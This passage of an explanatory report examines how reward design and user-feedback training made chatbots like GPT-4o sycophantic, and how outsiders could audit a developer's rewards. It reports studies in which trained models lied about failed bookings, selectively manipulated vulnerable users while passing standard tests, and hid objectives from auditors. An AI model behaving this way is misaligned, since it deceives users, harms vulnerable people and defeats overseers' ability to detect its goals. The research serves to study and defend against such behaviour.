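Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user approval. Simulated users talked to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and a language model estimated how each user would rate the answers. The researchers labelled conversations with especially high ratings as thumbs up and those with especially low ratings as thumbs down. They trained the model with a method that learns from individually labelled answers rather than pairs, then repeated the process using new conversations with the updated model. They chose four settings in which they expected problems.

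| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage it, even with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The good experience they had after making it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users made it |
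| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well outside the advice setting. The booking case also shows why OpenAI might need a separate reward for admitting that a task is impossible, because a user who can't see the error message will prefer a lie to that admission.

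Not everyone in a therapy-style chat would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of simulated users who did. Each user had a short background. Those of easily manipulated users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others suggested that the users made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%. The effect persisted when the backgrounds no longer mentioned gullibility, so the model could use other clues.

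Williams and colleagues warn that a real chatbot may get such clues from its memory of earlier conversations. There is no public evidence that GPT-4o targeted vulnerable users in this way, but this is one way the changes to memory and feedback in OpenAI's April update could have reinforced each other.

Ordinary evaluations missed the problem. The researchers ran the trained models on sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test of toxic language. Even models trained with only manipulable users often scored no worse than the original model, and when only 2% of users were manipulable, the difference disappeared. The test prompts didn't suggest a vulnerable user, so the models answered normally. An A/B test that averages over all users would also barely show harm to one in fifty, and those users would be clicking thumbs-up. To find the behaviour, a developer would have to inspect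 conversations like those in the training data, which outsiders don't have.

Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Drawing up to 75% of the training data from safety datasets improved scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the behaviour in therapy-style conversations. Using GPT-4o-mini to screen out harmful conversations before training often improved the model's behaviour, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead nudged users away from booking, which is harder to spot. The model's written reasoning was not much help, since the model nearly always justified harmful advice there as good for the user.

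These results show what can happen when training rewards almost nothing but simulated approval. GPT-4o was also rewarded for correctness and safety, and we can't tell from the experiment how large those rewards would have to be to prevent manipulation. The researchers found similar effects in models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by commercial standards. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training on longer ones proved unstable. The researchers also picked the situations themselves and used a language model to predict what users would like. They concede that the risky-choice setting in particular was unrealistic, but argue that a few real users who react this way would be enough.

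Experiments on live users would be expensive and, in these settings, hard to justify ethically. Meta's later test with hearts used real users and a mixture of rewards, both of which this study lacked. Meta measured much milder harm, but did not check whether the model treated some users differently.

### What user feedback is good for

Training on users' feedback can still improve a model. Liu and colleagues trained models on feedback found in users' follow-up messages, and the models improved on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark. They also had a strong model rewrite a weaker model's answers in response to users' complaints. The rewrites were not necessarily better than fresh answers the strong model gave without seeing the complaints, so at least some of the gain from such training may come from the stronger model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal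 that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a more favourable claim in its title. If that claim is right, a developer that replaced users with model judges would lose information.

Liu and colleagues say the feedback is noisy because some users want detail where others want brevity, and because a complaint may concern an earlier answer instead of the latest one. Errors of this kind partly cancel out when a reward model learns from millions of clicks, so a company with ChatGPT's traffic could get more out of this kind of feedback than academics with a public dataset. More clicks would not remove a consistent preference for agreement, so the developer would need another reward to counteract it.

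## What a list of reward components and weights can and cannot show

If OpenAI published the name and weight of every reward it used to train GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders would learn a good deal from the names and dates but could easily misread the weights. How much a reward counts also depends on the scale of its scores, the other rewards, and the prompts on which the developer uses it. The examples below use hypothetical numbers.

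### What a dated list would settle

A dated list of reward components and weights could answer some of the open factual questions about GPT-4o. It could show whether the thumbs reward was new in April 2025, which reward OpenAI meant by "primary", and whether the side-by-side choices that employees called LUPO had their own reward. If the list also covered later models, it would show whether OpenAI brought the thumbs reward back.

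Weights are most useful for comparing versions of one developer's model. Meta's weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts could be compared directly because nothing else in the training changed. A weight of 0.1 at another company could have a much stronger or weaker effect on training.

A developer can also train on user approval without any reward to list. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that needs no reinforcement learning. A company could apply it to millions of users' side-by-side choices and still truthfully publish a list of reinforcement learning rewards that contains no user feedback.

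### The same weight on two scales

Suppose a developer combines two rewards. The primary reward has a weight of 1 and scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one. The second reward has a weight of 0.1 and is a model's predicted probability of a thumbs-up, which is 0.03 higher for the flattering answer. That gap is small because thumbs-ups are rare, so all the predicted probabilities are low.

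| | Primary reward | Thumbs reward, raw | Thumbs reward, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer it favours | Candid | Flattering | Flattering |
| Gap between the answers | 0.3 | 0.03 | 4 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.4 |

With the raw scores, the candid answer wins easily. If the developer divides the thumbs scores by their standard deviation, 0.0075, which is a common way to bring rewards onto a similar scale, the gap between the two answers' thumbs scores becomes 4. The published weight is still 0.1, so the thumbs reward now contributes 0.4 and the flattering answer wins.

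A gap of four standard deviations is large, and at this weight the flattering answer wins only if it leads by more than three. The change would therefore mostly affect answers that users find unusually pleasing. But the developer could just as accurately describe the rescaled reward as a weight of 13.3 on the raw score. Most readers would find 13.3 alarming and 0.1 reassuring, although both describe the same training.

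Real rewards can differ this much in scale. Han and colleagues report that in Meta's experiment, the average helpfulness score was about 1.5 and the average predicted probability of a heart was about 0.02. The mismatch mattered less there because they used each reward on its own prompts to pick the best of four answers, and that choice depends only on the order of the scores.

Many developers rescale rewards inside the training algorithm. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm adds each answer's weighted rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Because GRPO adds the rewards before it divides, a reward whose scores vary widely can dominate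 the total even if the developer gave the others substantial weights. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, gives this as a reason to avoid GRPO when there are several rewards.

The alternative it describes comes from *GDPO* (2026), by Liu, Dong and colleagues, who work mostly at NVIDIA. They divide each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before applying the weights and adding the results. This prevents one reward from dominating just because of its scale, but it also stretches small differences. If all the answers to a prompt are almost equally likely to get a thumbs-up, the tiny differences between them end up with the same spread as large differences in accuracy. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore treats this kind of rescaling as an implicit form of reward weighting.

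An experiment with published weights suggests how much the choice of rescaling method can matter. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs using seven rewards. Passing every test had a weight of 0.60, structural similarity to a reference solution 0.30, running without an error 0.25, and speed 0.20. Correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation had weights of 0.05 each. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with three rescaling methods. It solved 15.8% of 228 test problems with GRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 24.1% with the researchers' own method. Chance may explain some of the difference, but a reader with only the seven weights could not have told the three models apart.

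The reader would also need the definition of each reward. In this experiment, a program could earn the speed reward only if it passed every test. Before training, the model's programs did so on about 15% of the test problems, so the speed reward probably applied to few of its answers at first.

Even on a common scale, a larger weight may not have the effect the developer wants. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. They address this by giving the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold. A model can probably learn to add a compliment more easily than to find the mistake in a user's budget, so an approval reward could have more influence than a reader would expect from its weight. A rule that gave this reward only for accurate answers might limit its influence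 better than a lower weight would, but a plain list of weights would not include that rule.

### How small additions add up

OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have tipped GPT-4o towards sycophancy. A weighted sum of rewards can produce this effect. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, which gives the candid answer a lead of 0.21. The developer then adds new signals, each with a weight of 0.1, that score the flattering answer 0.8 higher. Each signal reduces the lead by 0.08, so the candid answer still scores higher overall with one or two of them, but lower with three.

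The last column shows the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the candid answer over the flattering one. The calculation uses the formula for an ideally trained model, with the drift penalty $\beta$ set to 0.1.

| New signals | For the candid answer | For the flattering answer | Candid answer's lead | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 8.2 |
| One | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 3.7 |
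| Two | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Three | 0.21 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.74 |

With one or two new signals, the candid answer still has the higher reward, but adding the third reverses the order. The new signals then outweigh the primary reward on this pair of answers, despite a combined weight of 0.3 against 0.7, because they separate the answers by a much wider margin. A reader who saw only the weights might expect the primary reward to determine the order.

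The example shows that OpenAI's account is coherent, but it does not show that the account is true. Memory and fresher data are not rewards, so they could only have acted indirectly, for instance by changing the gaps.

A single new signal cuts the push towards candour by more than half, from 8.2 to 3.7. A developer could have noticed this before the order reversed by measuring how often the model flattered people after each change. If it checked only whether each change improved the usual metrics, it could have approved all three.

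It is also hard to attribute the reversal to one signal, because removing any of the three puts the candid answer ahead again. A company could correctly say that the signal from users' thumbs ratings was a cause and still leave readers thinking the other two were harmless. To separate the effects fully, it would have to train eight models, one for each combination of the three changes. It would need fewer to test only whether the thumbs signal was sufficient by itself, or necessary given the other changes.

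### What two checkpoints reveal

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An outsider with one checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and one from after it could in principle calculate the total reward, even if the developer had disclosed nothing about it.

The calculation starts from the objective. For a single prompt $x$, where $R(x,y)$ is the total reward of answer $y$, training tries to maximise

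$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left( R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

Lambert's formula for the ideally trained model, here called $\pi^*$, can be written as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solve this for $R$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

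$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term is the same whatever the model does. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, which confirms that $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. Its definition can then be turned round to give the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

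Rafailov and colleagues built their method on this equation. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ exactly for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it has the same value for all answers to a prompt, so it drops out when an outsider compares two of them, $A$ and $B$:

$$R(x,A) - R(x,B) = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \right)$$

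Suppose training halved the probability of a candid answer and quadrupled that of a flattering one. This raises the odds of the flattering answer over the candid one by a factor of eight. The natural logarithm of eight is about 2.08, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, the flattering answer's total reward must have been about 0.21 higher than the candid answer's.

An outsider can write a candid reply and a flattering one to any prompt, then calculate the probability that each checkpoint assigns to each reply. This requires access to both checkpoints' parameters or an interface that returns probabilities for text the outsider supplies, and ordinary access to a chatbot provides neither.

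### What behaviour alone leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. The main difficulty is that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, which Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the extreme case where every action earns zero, any behaviour is optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an algorithm can nearly match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. Similarly, someone could train a model to talk just like GPT-4o and still not know what OpenAI had rewarded.

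How much an outsider can learn about a system's rewards depends on the behaviour they observe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out for several cases in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the system always takes the best actions, the outsider learns which actions those are, but little about how much better they are than the rest. The outsider learns much more if the system takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, because the probabilities of its actions reflect how much better some are than others.

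A chatbot trained with a drift penalty resembles the second kind of system. The remaining uncertainty is mostly harmless, since Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards lead to the same ideal model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. For example, adding five points to the reward for every answer to a cookery question doesn't change the ideal model. But Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer knows the strength of the regularisation, here $\beta$. An outsider who doesn't know $\beta$ could work out which answer had the higher reward and the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, but not their absolute sizes.

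### From the total to the components

The two checkpoints reveal the total reward but not its parts. A flattering answer's lead of 0.21 could come from a thumbs reward, from a helpfulness reward that favours agreement, or from both. If the developer added the rewards together before training on them, the trained model can't be used to tell these sources apart. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that a GRPO update depends on an answer's rewards only through their weighted sum, so any two mixtures of rewards with the same sum have the same effect.

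An outsider who also had the component reward models could recover the weights. The outsider would score both answers in a pair with each reward model and write down one equation per pair, in which $\Delta$ means the difference between the two answers:

$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\beta}\, \Delta r_k$$

With two rewards, two pairs are enough. In the first pair, the primary reward scores the candid answer 0.3 higher, the thumbs reward scores it 0.8 lower, and the checkpoints give a difference in log ratios of 1.3. In the second pair, the three figures are 0.1 higher, 0.9 lower and −0.2. Writing $a$ for the primary weight divided by $\beta$ and $b$ for the thumbs weight divided by $\beta$, the equations are

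$$0.3a - 0.8b = 1.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1a - 0.9b = -0.2$$

The solution is $a = 7$ and $b = 1$, so the primary reward has seven times the weight of the thumbs reward, whatever $\beta$ is. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the weights are 0.7 and 0.1. A developer that had declared a ratio of twenty to one would need to explain the discrepancy.

With a real model the equations would not fit exactly, so the outsider would use thousands of pairs and look for the weights that fit best. The outsider would need pairs in which one response scores higher on helpfulness and the other on predicted hearts, such as a blunt correction and a warm but mistaken reply. Han and colleagues found that the two scores usually rose and fell together, and if they always did, no amount of data could separate their weights.

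A poor fit on new pairs might mean that the developer left a reward off the list, used a rule that a weighted sum doesn't capture, such as a threshold, or trained in a way that differed greatly from the formula. A good fit would support the declared list but not prove it, because a different set of rewards could produce similar totals.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that training finds the best possible model. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and Skalse and colleagues note that the algorithms used in practice are often not guaranteed to reach the optimum. GRPO also clips its updates, so once a word's probability has moved by more than a set proportion from its earlier value, the algorithm gives no incentive to move it further in that direction during that step. A large difference in reward may therefore have a smaller effect on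 the checkpoints than the formula predicts.

Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation adds another distortion. Suppose two answers to one prompt differ by 0.2 in total reward, and so do two answers to another, but the standard deviations of the two groups are 0.1 and 0.4. The rescaled gaps are then 2 and 0.5, so an outsider who applied the formula with a single $\beta$ would wrongly infer that the first gap in total reward was four times the second. In an example with three rewards that Hu and colleagues constructed, a single large-scale reward accounts for 91.1% of the variance GRPO uses to rescale the total, so its scale largely determines how strongly the model learns from all three.

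Sometimes the rewards don't combine into a single total that an outsider could recover, as in Meta's experiment, where each reward had its own prompts. Training can also change answers that a reward never applied to, as happened when mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. An outsider comparing checkpoints would see those answers change and might wrongly conclude that they had been rewarded directly.

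The method could still be useful, but its results would be estimates with an unknown error. A researcher could measure the error by training an open model with known reward weights, using the developer's algorithm, and checking how well the method recovers those weights. This would require the developer to disclose the algorithm and its main settings along with the weights.

### Influences that no weight list contains

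The mix of prompts can matter as much as the weights. For example, the thumbs reward might strongly favour flattery when people ask for personal advice and be neutral when they ask about mathematics. If the developer raised the share of advice prompts from 10% to 40% without changing any weights, four times as much of the training would reward flattery.

A developer that selects fine-tuning data by users' approval changes the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ but not the rewards. Suppose the selection doubles the odds of a flattering answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward would have to favour that answer by $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.07, to have the same effect. That is nearly as much as each new signal contributed in the accumulation example. An outsider who compared the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning would miss this increase, because it was already present in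 the earlier checkpoint.

The order of the training stages would make no difference in the ideal case. If a second stage starts from the result of the first and measures drift from there, the two exponents simply add:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R_1(x,y)/\beta_1 + R_2(x,y)/\beta_2}$$

The order of training stages can affect the resulting model, though in theory it would not. Real stages are short and imperfect, and a later one can partly undo an earlier one. A developer that trained for accuracy first and approval last could end up with a more flattering model than one that used the same rewards in the reverse order.

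A preference for approval is hardest to see when it is part of a reward with another name. Suppose a "helpfulness" model's score is in effect four parts accuracy and one part approval. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, approval has an effective weight of 0.14, even though the list contains no approval reward. The developer may not know this either. The approval part could come from thumbs data in the reward model's training set, or from paid raters who liked agreeable answers. To find it, outsiders would need to test the helpfulness model itself on candid and flattering answers, much as Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models.

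### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a fuller kind of disclosure, in which designers would document what a system optimises before deploying it. This would complement existing documents about models and datasets. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a template with six sections: the system's basic details, the intent behind the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and maintenance.

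Several of the template's questions cover what a list of weights omits. Designers have to state which measures are part of the reward and which they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward. An honest answer would distinguish a thumbs-up that trains a model from one that only helps decide whether to release it. Other questions cover whether the designers combined several terms and how they chose the scaling, whether they reweighted, filtered or discarded data, whether a fixed order of training had a surprisingly strong effect, and any known cases of reward hacking.

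Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the most distinctive part. Designers would record each update, the reason for it and what they had learned since the last one. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) extends this to systems that don't formally use reinforcement learning but still adapt to data from their use. A changelog like this for GPT-4o would have shown whether the thumbs signal was new.

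The template is weak because it asks for descriptions without requiring numbers, reward models or checkpoints. "We scaled the terms to balance user satisfaction and accuracy" would be an acceptable answer. The researchers wrote their own sample report, on Meta's 2022 chatbot BlenderBot 3, in correspondence with the chatbot's designers, who had released a good deal of material. The report lists users' thumbs votes among the performance metrics, but still leaves as an open question how Meta would weight data from users against the paid labels from the initial training.

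It does contain one useful measurement, a comparison of users' feedback with paid workers' judgments of a sample of the same messages. The workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, so likes were a somewhat less reliable guide to the workers' opinions. A developer could publish this kind of comparison without revealing anything about its rewards.

### Matching the disclosure to the claim

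A developer can make a particular claim testable without publishing everything. The minimum it needs to disclose depends on the claim, and for some claims a list of weights is hardly relevant.

A developer that says it fixed sycophancy may mean that the model no longer flatters people or that it removed the cause. Outsiders can test the first claim by running the same conversations on the old and new versions, if the old one is still available. The test should leave out any system prompt that tells the model to avoid flattery. Behaviour alone can't confirm the second claim, because a penalty for sycophancy could hide the effect of an approval reward that is still in use.

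The disclosures in the table assume that the developer supplies genuine records.

| Claim | Least disclosure that would test it | Why the weights alone would not |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not train on thumbs" | The sources of all post-training data, including the data behind every reward model and the rules for selecting fine-tuning examples | Thumbs data can shape a "helpfulness" reward or the starting model |
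| "User feedback plays a small part" | Each reward's weighted scores, after rescaling, for a random sample of training answers, and the share of prompts on which it applied | A small weight can have a large effect if the scores vary widely |
| "This signal caused the fault" | Results of one sycophancy test on the faulty model, on a version trained without the signal, and on a version with the signal as the only change | Several changes may have been necessary, and some may not be rewards |
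| "We fixed it", meaning the behaviour | Access to the old and new models, with and without their system prompts | The same weights can produce different behaviour |
| "We fixed it", meaning the cause | The evidence for the cause, and a record of what changed in the rewards, data and prompts between the two versions | A lower weight on one reward leaves other routes open, including old answers reused as training examples |

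## Experiments in finding and verifying a model's training goals

Disclosing rewards adds little if outsiders can learn just as much by questioning the finished chatbot. Researchers have used auditing games to test whether they can. In these games, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and another group tries to find it. Auditors who can only chat with a model can usually tell that it flatters people. They need more access to find out why, and confirming that a developer used the rewards it declared is even harder.

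### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that objective. The model was an extreme case of an assistant that seeks approval. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

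Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill. A team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game by chatting with the model, searching its training data and using interpretability tools, which analyze a model's internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, often failing because it stuck to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

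Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning instead of exact wording, were key to winning the game. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. An auditor could also notice such a habit in ordinary conversation, but winning requires finding the goal behind it.

This is fairly good evidence that inside access helps, but it probably overstates what a search of real feedback data would find. Marks and colleagues taught their model about the flaws partly through documents that described them, so a search could find those descriptions. A company's thumbs data contains clicks, with no document explaining what they reward. Anthropic also developed its agent on the same game it used for testing, and warns that the results may not be representative.

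### How much chat alone can find

Sheshadri and colleagues compared more kinds of access on more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The behaviours included flattering users, agreeing with users who were wrong, and steering conversations towards emotional attachment. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

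| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A way to make the model continue its own answer, the user's next message or plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

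The best tools needed more access than an ordinary chat window allows, but they did not examine the model's internals. One of them has the model write what the user might say next, which can reveal the kind of user that appeared in its training. A developer could give auditors this access without sharing the model's parameters.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training to keep it secret. With the stronger kind, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. The agents often used good tools poorly or followed false leads, so a skilled person might get better results with the same tools.

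The results for sycophancy depended on its form. By chat alone, the agent reliably found general flattery and emotional bonding, but it identified models that deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs. This rose to 41 of 64 when it could also read Petri's conversations. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally. Chat and tools for examining the model's internals rarely exposed this behaviour. Making the model write users' messages, with a second model supplying the prompts, exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one tested model and 14 of 16 on another, because the tested model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

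That last case resembles the models that manipulated only vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. An auditor can tell from a few conversations that a chatbot flatters everyone, but if it flatters only a small group, the auditor has to guess who belongs to that group or get the model to reveal it.

Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give their agent any training data, reward models or earlier checkpoints, so their success rates can't show whether disclosing these would help. They do cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. They also caution that behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely, for example as a side effect of a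 reward.

### The case for testing behaviour alone

An outsider who only wants to know whether a chatbot is sycophantic may not need any disclosure. A behavioural test can detect flattery whether it came from thumbs ratings, paid raters or old fine-tuning data, and it requires only access to the product. If the test shows that a model endorses a user's delusions, the company should fix the problem whatever the cause.

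Such tests can now be automated. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool in which one model, the auditor, holds long simulated conversations with the model under test and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. To limit bias, it used five models from three companies as both auditors and judges, producing 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. One measure was how much a model encouraged users' delusions, which Anthropic calls an extreme form of sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 encouraged them much less often than earlier Claude models did.

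Before releasing Petri, Anthropic tested several OpenAI models with a related agent. It was somewhat concerned about potential harm from misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its tests did not depend on a list of OpenAI's rewards. Anthropic says it has used Petri to help assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

In April 2025, such a test might well have helped more than a published list of rewards, because OpenAI knew its own rewards but had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

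Petri's behavioural scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they average over many scenarios that aren't meant to provoke the behaviour in question. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the conversations more realistic, which should reduce this problem.

It is harder to tell whether good behaviour in a test will last. A model that has learned to please its graders might be candid only because it has learned that candour is rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain coding style while users preferred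 the opposite, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows graders when users want something else.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In two tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they trained three models to be sycophantic, one towards users, one towards graders and one towards OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified all three targets on short programming tasks.

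A developer could use the same method to test whether training on user feedback makes a model put users' wishes above other considerations. An outsider would need permission to fine-tune the model, and would need checkpoints from training to see when the tendency arose. Even then, the result would not show which reward component caused the tendency.

Behavioural tests alone also do not establish what caused the flattery or whether the developer has removed the cause. Knowing both would help predict the behaviour of the next model, which may be trained with the same rewards in a different mixture.

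### Looking inside a reward model

If OpenAI released the reward model that it trained on users' clicks, outsiders could see directly what it scored highly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten open reward models this way. They used each model to score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

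Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different words, one to "LOVE" and the other to "freedom". Some models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, even though the question was about something good. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. A developer that checked only how well its reward model predicted raters' choices could easily miss such a bias.

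The models' scores were on very different scales, which affects what a weight means. One model's scores had a variance below 0.001 and another's had a variance of about 12, so the second model's standard deviation was more than 100 times as large.

For a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, auditors would learn more from scoring whole answers than single words. They could write a candid and a flattering reply to each of several thousand prompts, vary one feature at a time, and measure how the score changed. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual mistakes in a similar way. Auditors would only need to submit text and receive scores, so a developer could allow such a test without publishing the model. But Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major industry or non-profit lab had openly released a reward model.

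Releasing the feedback data would not fully reveal what a reward model favors, because that also depends on the pretrained model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same data with the same settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions gave them to words about relationships. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing.

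In the researchers' main experiments, about 100,000 pairs were enough to reduce the difference substantially, and ChatGPT reportedly collects far more comparisons than that. But reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. In another pair of models, which a different team had trained with a different method, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs. The researchers did not measure sycophancy, so it is unknown whether a bias toward flattery carries over from the starting model in the same way. An outsider trying to rebuild a reward based on thumbs ratings would still need to know which model the developer had started from.

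### Describing feedback data in words

Researchers can also examine the feedback itself. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presented a way to turn preference data into short written principles that people can inspect for bias. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a method that predicts people's choices better and doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for.

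The method converts each pair of answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network then expresses the difference using a few of 32 features. A language model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

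The researchers applied the method to seven public datasets. In votes from LM Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points. A company that trained on such votes to climb the leaderboard would be rewarding its model for refusing less. In an older dataset from Anthropic, by contrast, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, framing things optimistically and leaving out criticism raised it by 12 points. This style is close to the flattery that users complained about in GPT-4o.

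When predicting people's choices, these features achieved on average 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. What they missed could include subtle preferences that matter in training. The results are correlations, so people may have preferred an answer for some other reason that tends to accompany a feature. But Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice.

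The method would suit the side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT reportedly collects. OpenAI could run it on a sample and publish the descriptions and effect sizes without publishing any conversations. Or it could give an outside auditor the pairs of answers and users' choices but withhold the prompts, since adding them did not improve predictions. Withholding them would protect privacy only partly, because an answer often repeats details from the prompt.

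Thumbs ratings would need a different version of the method, because there is no second answer to subtract. The method also can't detect a preference for a trait if the two answers in a pair never differed in it. If both answers in every pair were equally flattering, for example, the choices would not show whether users liked flattery.

In LM Arena data, Movva and colleagues relabelled the examples in which people had preferred harmful answers to refusals. This improved safety by 37% on a benchmark for reward models without reducing overall performance. A developer could try relabelling votes for flattery in the same way.

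### Was the declared reward the one used?

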